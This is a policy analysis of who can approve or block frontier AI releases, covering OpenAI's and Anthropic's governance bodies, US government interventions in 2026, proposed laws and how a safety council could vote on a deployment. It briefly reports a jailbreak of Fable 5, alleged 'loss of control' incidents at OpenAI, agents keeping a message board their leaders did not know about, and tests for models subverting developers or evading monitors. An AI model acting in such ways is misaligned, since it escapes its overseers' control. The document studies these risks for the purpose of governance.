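Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general can in principle intervene if the committee clears a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But the attorneys general would first have to learn what the committee knew and why it approved the model. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every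 quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, but a model could easily go on sale between two meetings.

OpenAI can also ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI did so to make a stock-market listing easier. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing. Investors would probably want to know this too before buying shares, since a committee that can stop the next product affects the company's value.

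### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's arrangement took its current form when the company listed on the stock market. It completed the listing on 20 November after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company has five classes of shares, and most of the votes have little to do with economic ownership. Its Class N shares are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N.

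| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who form a board majority | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
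| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic created the trust because the directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests but do not have to answer to the public. The trust is meant to have five members with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, who cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. These rules make the trust more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board.

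According to Anthropic's October registration statement, the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of directors through its Class T share. It has used this power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. It does not vote on other shareholder matters.

Class F gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on those other matters, including elections for the remaining board seats. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F votes, so Dario Amodei cannot control them alone. A majority normally decides, though some decisions need more support, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A holders' vote. The weight of the Class F votes adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock, so new shares do not dilute the founders' control.

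The founders also own ordinary shares. Each had roughly 243 million Class A shares, including certain options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the listing price, that is about $20 billion each. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens their personal motive to approve a risky release but does not remove it entirely, because a founder may care a great deal about how much the charities receive.

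If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then decide general matters, and the trust would keep its right to choose a board majority. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so ordinary shareholders would need longer to replace the directors they elect.

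### How others can change or overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the most detailed early account, describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

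Anthropic deliberately gave shareholders a way to override the trust, because it regarded the trust as an experiment and its investors wanted protection if the trustees acted badly. Some override seems reasonable, since five people who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes and nobody else could easily remove them. But the override weakens the trust most when a lot of money is at stake, because shareholders have much more reason to fight new directors who are about to shelve a product worth billions of dollars than to fight an appointment they can tolerate.

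In June 2026 Fortune reported on a paper that still said a supermajority of investors held this power. The listing changed which holders matter most. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Class E therefore deserves more attention than its limited votes and lack of economic value might suggest. According to Libnanews, the Class T share also has its own conditions for amendment.

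People the trust is supposed to hold accountable therefore control the override. Dario Amodei runs the company, his sister Daniela is its president and chairs its board, and other founders work in senior roles. Employees may take the mission seriously, and some may know more about a model's dangers than the trustees do. But they also own stock that would gain from a successful launch, and their managers could campaign for their votes. The override would be safer if Anthropic had to wait several months between proposing a change to the trust and holding the vote, and if the trustees could publish their objections in the meantime. Founders and employees could still correct a bad trust, but they could not quickly remove one that had just opposed a release.

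The size of the required majority matters as much as who votes. A small group of worried researchers could protect the trust if nearly all employees must agree, but a popular chief executive might win the vote in a week if a bare majority is enough. Anyone who relies on the trust should check the charter for the threshold, whether it counts all employees or only those who vote, and whether the trustees receive notice, because these details determine how independent the trust can be in a serious dispute.

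### Could the trust stop a release on Friday?

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, management decides whether to release a model and then informs the board and the trust. If the trustees think a planned release is unsafe, they can object and ask the directors they chose to call a board meeting. A majority of directors could stop the release, because the board has authority over management.

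If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but they would have to find candidates who could understand the evidence and were willing to join within three days. The new directors would owe duties of their own, so they could not simply follow the trustees' instructions. They would have to weigh shareholders' returns as well as safety, since Anthropic has no reported equivalent of OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A new director could therefore decide in good faith that the release should go ahead.

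The trust also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would need a board willing to do so. Libnanews likewise says the trust appoints directors and gives advice but does not set strategy or run the business day to day.

The trust's only approval right over deployment is narrow, covering Risk Reports that rely heavily on the risks of rivals' models. Otherwise management can release a model without the trust's consent. When Anthropic delayed its Mythos model and the training of its next model, it presented the decisions as its own choice. The delays are some evidence of how management behaves, but they are not examples of the trust using its power.

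Anthropic could reply that the trust is being judged by a task it was never meant to do. Directors who know that the trustees can remove them may pay attention to safety long before a release date, and may appoint a chief executive who needs no last-minute veto. This is a serious argument, since a well-chosen board can also influence hiring, budgets and research. But outsiders can hardly measure that influence, and the trust would have to choose directors willing to oppose the founders. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

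Anthropic has also set up a safety and risk committee on its board, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it belongs to the company's own board, so it does not add an outside approver, though it may help the board ask better questions.

OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to having an approval gate over releases. Its committee has a stated power to halt a specific model and has apparently delayed some, whereas Anthropic's trust can act only through other people in nearly every case. The trust is more independent than OpenAI's committee, though, and already holds a special share. Adding a right to consent to a few dangerous steps would turn that share into an approval gate, provided the founders and employees could not quickly remove the right. OpenAI would need fewer legal changes but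 would have to find directors and staff who do not depend on the company.

The table uses the position in early September 2026 for OpenAI and after the November listing for Anthropic.

| Power | OpenAI on paper | OpenAI shown in use | Anthropic on paper | Anthropic shown in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one release | The committee can halt it | Two formal requests for delay; details not public | No general power; the trust must approve some Risk Reports | No reported case |
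| Stop internal use or tests | Possible, but the contract's scope is not public | No reported case | No direct power; the trust can ask the board to act | No reported case |
| Choose and remove directors | The nonprofit appoints all of them and can remove them | Two appointed in July, both to both boards | The trust elects and removes a majority | The trust has elected directors; no reported removal to stop a release |
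| Obtain information | The chair sees what the company's board sees; the nonprofit can demand staff and access | The committee has asked for more data; no visible staff of its own | Management informs the trust of its decisions | No reported dispute |
| Protect its own powers | The nonprofit must approve changes that harm its Class N rights; California gets 21 days' notice | No known attempt to weaken them | Separate conditions for changing Class T | No known attempt to weaken them |
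| Overrule the outside body | The nonprofit's board could change the committee's authority after warning California | No reported case | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | No reported case |

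## When a government controls the release

A private approver can stop a release only if the developer has given it that right, whereas a government can sometimes order the developer to stop. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that the company had released three days earlier. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. These are the clearest cases so far of an outsider stopping or slowing a frontier release, and neither followed a published procedure.

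### June and July 2026 by date

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they released such a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under section 3(c), agencies may not use this part of the order as authority to require a licence or clearance.

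| Date | What happened | Order or request? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | An order to agencies, voluntary for developers |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Neither |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone | Legal order |
| 25 June | Press reports reveal that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Request |
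| 26 June | OpenAI starts a limited preview; the government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Request for OpenAI, partial relief from the order for Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | End of the legal order |
| 7 July | A source says OpenAI has a "green light", which the White House denies | Disputed |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Neither |

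Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The government learned of their report and sent Anthropic a directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

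The directive covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Export rules can affect domestic use because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

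The government has not published the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* infers that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

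OpenAI received no comparable order. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to begin with a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, which cites The Information. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that about 20 customers had access at first. OpenAI's public account in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) was milder, saying only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

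Commerce Department staff then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had cleared the wider launch, but a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

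The denial is correct about the executive order, which gives nobody the right to approve a release. It is less convincing about what happened, because OpenAI postponed a general launch at the government's request and went ahead after government testing. If officials never formally approve anything, a developer has no decision to challenge and the public can't hold anyone responsible for the outcome.

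The dispute continued after both models returned. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the government was also deciding who could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the companies' programmes for giving powerful cyber models to defenders. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the White House again called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

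### What made the interventions work

Anthropic had little choice but to comply. A company that deliberately breaks export controls can face criminal charges, and Anthropic was about to go public. It could also comply within hours because the models ran on servers it controlled or rented.

OpenAI legally had a choice, but it had just watched the government take a rival's best products off the market. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) concluded that AI companies now needed to keep the government happy. OpenAI said it agreed to a limited preview because that seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The threat of similar action may not fully explain the decision, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's models went offline.

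Even so, both companies lacked things that a developer would normally expect from a regulator:

- **Criteria.** Neither company could look up which test results would allow a release. A source told Axios that a shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is might have made the export controls unnecessary.
- **Reasons.** The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On the day of the directive, Anthropic had only verbal evidence from the government.
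- **A deadline.** Anthropic did not announce an end date for the order or a date by which the government had to review it. The controls lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview.
- **An appeal.** The 2018 export law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. If the department did rely on it, Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers. OpenAI had only a request, which leaves a court little to review.

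Without published reasons, it is hard to judge whether the government was right about Fable 5. Anthropic says its tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos, who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the action. During the shutdown, however, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The intervention therefore led to a safeguard against what may have been a minor weakness, but it also took the product away from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people.

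On the day it received the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent, fair and clear process set out in law by Congress. OpenAI also asked for a repeatable process. Knowing the rules in advance would help both companies, as well as any official who had to refuse a politically popular model.

### The confidential testing framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Officials also did not disclose the tests or when companies would begin using them, Wang (2026) reported at the time in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed the text at a meeting in Washington. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: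 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Some of the framework's contents have reached the press. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies review it. The framework appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download.

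The framework reportedly also limits employees' access to a model during the review. That could slow internal deployment, which most release rules do not cover. But a developer that wants to keep using its model internally can decline to submit it, and if the model is ready to launch when the review starts, employees may already have used it for months.

The framework was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say whether a company took part. Altman did say OpenAI had submitted Astra, its next flagship model, and that the process was productive. Civil society groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies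 because they have seen rules that most open-source developers have not.

The government has sound reasons to keep some of the tests classified, since the questions could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadline for an answer or the name of the official in charge, so the government could publish these.

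### Who can block a release under other rules

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' worth, so a company might prefer the fine to a long withdrawal, although refusing would invite further action.

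A provider can put a model on the market without the Commission's consent. The Commission can act only after it has found a problem, which limits what it can do about weights that people have already copied. But providers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, a clearer route than Anthropic had in June.

Audit laws in California and Illinois rely on inspection and disclosure. An auditor can find that a developer has not followed its own safety procedures, but an audit does not by itself delay a launch. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer does not need the state's consent to release a model, and California's separate agreement with OpenAI over its restructuring does not require that consent either.

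**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a one-page voluntary agreement with Trump. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they are entering computer systems in unintended ways.
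2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

A board committee with this mandate might delay a release until management had made the repairs. But its members are company directors, so this would not be outside approval. The auditor can only report. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

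CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed on some dates at a meeting on 3 December. They are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. Outsiders can use these dates to check whether the companies keep their promises, provided the companies publish who the auditors are and what they may see.

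**Bills in Congress.** The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is the closest of the current proposals to an approval gate. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so the NSA would not have a full approval right.

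The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 23 July 2026). It would mostly require transparency and outside assessment. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have a third party certify that they followed it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, licensed private bodies would also judge whether very large developers' safeguards were good enough. These bodies could criticise a release but could not stop it.

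Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so this power would cover more than sales to customers. The bill would also override state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to BillTrack50. It could therefore weaken the audit laws in California and Illinois while giving the federal government a power that neither state has.

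A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to have their models tested by the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers could not deploy a model without complying and would pay steep daily fines for violations. The bill appears to require only that developers take part in the tests, so a developer could comply even if its model did badly, unless the final rules also required a minimum result.

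| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Can an outsider block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and testing framework | In use, voluntary | No formal power; the government can test and advise |
| EU AI Act | In force | Not beforehand; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards |
| State audit laws | Adopted in California and Illinois | No; auditors inspect and report |
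| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No; an outside auditor reports to the board |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Yes, unless the government misses its review deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Only in an emergency, by order of the Commerce Secretary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Bill | The developer must take part in testing, but may not have to pass |

### The case for licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer would legally need government consent to release a model. Supporters often point to drug approval, in which the manufacturer must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. By contrast, a frontier AI developer can usually release a model unless somebody produces a strong enough reason to stop it.

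American drug law shows why the default rule matters. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended its review. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market in the early 1960s by repeatedly returning its application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. The default in the American AI Security Act is much closer to the 1938 rule.

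Licensing would also ease the competitive pressure that undermines voluntary promises, because every American developer would need a licence. Gottheimer says private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace an official review. Without access to intelligence about a foreign military, an evaluator can hardly judge whether a model would help that military attack a power grid.

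The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug trial tests one substance against one condition, while people use a frontier model for thousands of purposes and its developer changes it often. A regulator could license a model for specified uses, as the FDA approves drugs, and require a new licence when the model's use changes. Officials would then not have to certify that a general-purpose model is safe in every respect.

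### Objections and replies

#### Political misuse

A president who controls licences could reward friendly companies and punish critics. The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, so some people suspected that the June directive was meant to target the company rather than address the danger. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected that appointees were choosing "who's in and who's out" with no law, process or oversight. The government treated OpenAI similarly two weeks later, which is some evidence against a vendetta, although it only made a request of OpenAI, whereas it had given Anthropic an order.

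The main reply is that the government intervened without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not keep politics out of releases. A good statute would require published criteria and written reasons, and would let developers challenge decisions in court. Trahan also wants a civilian agency in charge, which outsiders can question more easily than a security agency. These protections would make favouritism harder to hide, but the regulator would not be fully independent if the president could dismiss its head at will, and Congress's power to prevent such dismissals is contested.

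#### Weak agencies

The Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would be a natural choice to advise on licences, but it is in poor shape. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent head. Axios puts the budget at $15 million and cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the unit needs $84 million.

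The testing unit's independence is also in doubt. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. In June officials told the unit to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. More recently they asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. A regulator in this position might approve almost anything, or might hold up a model because the regulator could not finish the tests.

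Funding is easier to fix than hiring. The $84 million is about 0.1% of what Anthropic alone owes for computing over a year, and developers could pay for reviews through fees, as drug companies do for the FDA. But fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. The regulator could use licensed private testers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, but these testers would need protection from the developers who pay them. Congress should build up this capacity before it makes a licence compulsory, or begin with a narrow requirement for the cyber and biological dangers that existing tests measure best.

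#### Delay and foreign competition

Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, warned in June that limiting access to American models would undermine the country's race with China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems performed as well as the best American ones on cyber tasks. A delay can also keep new tools from the people who repair software flaws. Other critics fear that the rules will protect the largest companies, which can most easily pay for lawyers and wait a month.

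Sacks was less concerned about a short review. When the White House cut the proposed period from 90 days to 30, he called it "a game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. A developer can run its own final tests during a government review, and security teams can have early access at the same time. A threshold based on capability would exempt most small developers. These measures reduce the burden of review, but they do not solve the problem of foreign models. An American licence could cover a Chinese company's paid service in the United States, but officials could do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

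#### Constitutional and administrative law

A president probably cannot create a general licence for AI models without Congress, and Trump's order says it does not attempt to. Courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency takes over a decision of great economic and political importance. Since 2024 they have also interpreted unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. An agency that stretched an old export law into a permanent licensing system would therefore risk losing in court.

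Even a clear statute could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and makes courts suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to model weights or to access through a company's servers. A developer would probably have a stronger speech argument for publishing weights than for selling access to an agent that can operate other people's computers.

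The government could answer that it wants to regulate what a model does, not the ideas it expresses. In 2001 another appeals court accepted a similar argument when it upheld a ban on distributing code that unlocked DVDs. The Supreme Court has also allowed some licensing of speech under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, it required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court to justify any ban, where a judge had to rule promptly. A licence for frontier models would be easier to defend if Congress limited it to serious physical and cyber dangers and gave developers similar protections.

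## Running a shareholder-style vote on a deployment

A private approver needs a procedure as well as a right to refuse. Without a procedure, it will argue with the developer at every release about who should have voted and what they should have seen first. Shareholder votes are a well-tested model. A defined group of shareholders receives information beforehand and decides by a fixed threshold. If the vote is binding, the board cannot go ahead unless the threshold is met.

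A trust with a special share could cast its vote with one signature, but its trustees would still have to agree on how to vote. This section uses the example of a five-member safety council that must consent before a developer releases a new model.

### From the share register to the safety council

The table sets Delaware's usual rules, most of them from the Delaware Code, beside rules that the council could adopt.

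| Step | Shareholder vote | Council vote on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Who may vote | One vote a share, unless the charter differs; holders may appoint a proxy | One vote a member, with a named alternate for each |
| Record date | The board may fix a date 10 to 60 days before the meeting | The day the developer applies |
| Notice | 10 to 60 days; for a special meeting, it must state the purpose | 20 working days, with the full information package |
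| Quorum | A majority of the voting shares; the charter may lower this to a third | Four of the five members |
| Threshold | A majority of the shares present, unless the law or charter differs | A fixed number of consents |
| Conflicts | Shareholders may generally vote in their own interest | A member with a conflict stands down and the alternate votes |
| Count | At listed companies, inspectors swear to be impartial and certify the result | An outside secretary keeps the votes sealed until all are in, then certifies them |

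In a company, the record date fixes the list of who may vote, even though shares keep changing hands. For a council, it prevents anyone from replacing a sceptical member after an application is submitted. The model's version needs to be fixed too, because developers often keep adjusting a model until launch. The application should include a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Consent would then cover that version and a short list of permitted repairs.

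Under Delaware's default threshold, attending and abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because a proposal needs a majority of the shares present. The council should likewise require a fixed number of consents. If it compared only yes votes with no votes, one member could approve a release while the other four abstained.

Delaware shareholders can also act without a meeting if holders with enough votes sign written consents. The consents must reach the company within 60 days of the first one, and the company tells the other shareholders afterwards. This is quick, but if the council voted this way, management could collect signatures from the most willing members before those members had heard from the others. The council could use written consents for routine matters if every member first received the package and any member could call a meeting.

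The rules on conflicts of interest should be stricter than those in company law. A member who owns shares in the developer or a rival, or works for either, should not vote. An unsolicited job offer should not count as a conflict if the member turns it down, because otherwise a developer could disqualify its critics by offering them jobs.

### What the council receives and who certifies it

Council members need a short document they can read closely and a full file that their technical advisers can search, because five part-time members could not work through the full file themselves in 20 days. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI says its outside assessors may receive, depending on the task: saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff.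 These materials are a reasonable start for the full file.

The short document should state the claims that the case for release depends on. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI does this. thezvi reproduces its four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A council could ask for the evidence for and against each claim and a list of questions the evaluator could not answer. It would also need to know who will get access, which safeguards will be on, and how the developer would withdraw the model.

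Management should write down what counts as a pass before it runs a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow this rule from medical trials, where researchers register their measure of success beforehand so that they cannot change it to fit the result. The package should also cover every relevant incident, including those that management considers minor. In a lawsuit also reported by ITPro, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". A council that had heard only about the Hugging Face attack would badly underestimate how often containment fails.

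A senior officer of the developer should certify that the package is complete. One signature is weak evidence, because a senior officer may not know what is missing. OpenAI's leaders, for example, did not know about the agents' message board when they responded to the July server crash. The officer should collect signed statements from the heads of research, security and testing, each saying which records they searched. If an important omission is found later, the consent should lapse until the council has reviewed the new material, which gives management a reason to search properly the first time.

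The evaluator should sign a second certificate listing what it asked for and did not get, since the gap can be large. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask it for statements about things they have learned informally, according to a report carried by Boise State Public Radio. If a developer declines to confirm something that matters to a release, the council should treat the point as unproven and hold it against the application.

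Confidentiality is a fair concern, because the package might describe an unpatched security flaw or a valuable training method. Delaware's inspection rules are too narrow here. A shareholder may inspect papers that went to the board, but the company can redact whatever does not relate to the shareholder's stated purpose, and has five business days to respond before the shareholder can go to court. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticises a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, under which developers would publish safety reports with "appropriate redactions". She considers that category broad enough to hide almost anything. She would have developers file a full version confidentially with a regulator and let somebody else settle disputed redactions.

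The council could copy this by reading the full version in a secure room and publishing a summary. For a few details, such as the steps for making a pathogen, only the evaluator and one or two members with security clearance need access, and they can tell the others whether the details change the conclusion. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a reason and an end date for anything withheld from the public. They would also leave objecting employees' names out of the public summary so that junior staff can disagree safely.

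### When the council does not answer

Under an approval right, a deployment cannot go ahead until the council says yes, so the developer wants the council to have clear information early. The developer may gain from sending 3,000 confusing pages just before a holiday if the council has only a veto, because the deployment then goes ahead unless the council objects. But an approval right also lets a lazy or overworked council hold up a safe model without having to defend a refusal.

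OpenAI's June 2026 proposals would require government testers to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the testers could only recommend changes. If they missed their deadline because they lacked staff or hardware, the developer could deploy without penalty. Khan objects that this rule would constrain developers least when the testers were busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

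Silence after an extended deadline should still count as a no for general releases and published weights, and the body that appoints the council should have to replace members who miss that deadline. For small updates to a model the council has already cleared, giving the council five days to veto is enough, provided the developer can reverse the update.

### Delay and bargaining

A developer can pressure the council by announcing a launch date before it applies for approval, then sending the evidence in pieces. It may also try to postpone a vote it expects to lose. Delaware companies can often adjourn a shareholder meeting for up to 30 days without sending a new notice, unless the board fixes a new record date (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026). The quorum from the first session carries over. An adjournment gives voters time to read late information, but managers can also use it to lobby.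 Only the council should be able to adjourn its vote, and only once for each application.

The council can delay a deployment by asking for another test each time it receives an answer. It may do this out of caution, or because members fear blame for a bad release more than they mind waiting. A fixed timetable limits both sides. The council might have five working days to say whether the package is complete, and would have to list everything missing at once. It would then have 20 working days to decide, with one extension of ten. Later questions would not pause the countdown unless new facts had emerged.

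A council could also abuse its position by demanding something unrelated in exchange for its consent, which economists call hold-up. If a new model would add a tenth to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of roughly $190 million a day, each week of delay would cost the company about $133 million, and it might pay $20 million to avoid one. The council might ask for a donation to a safety charity, a board seat or a change in the company's position on a bill. Even if the cause is good, such a deal would give the council a reason to object to safe models and teach the developer that it can buy consent to dangerous ones.

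A closed list of grounds makes this harder. The council could refuse only because:

- the package is incomplete or misleading;
- a promised test is missing, or the model failed it;
- a safeguard does not work as described;
- the cause of an earlier incident remains unfixed; or
- the release creates a serious risk to people outside the company that the safeguards do not address.

The last ground is broad, but without it the council could not refuse a deployment over a danger that nobody foresaw when the list was written. Its members should give written reasons within two working days of a refusal, citing the evidence and saying what would change their minds. If the developer thinks the reasons fall outside the list, it can challenge them while the model stays unreleased. Both sides should disclose any offer of money, jobs or favours connected with the vote.

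The council can give conditional consent instead of approving or rejecting a deployment outright. For example, it might allow 1,000 vetted users for 30 days with a named safeguard switched on. The permission would then end unless the council renewed it. Every condition should reduce a risk on the list, so the council couldn't require a charity donation. An engineer should also be able to check whether the developer has met each condition.

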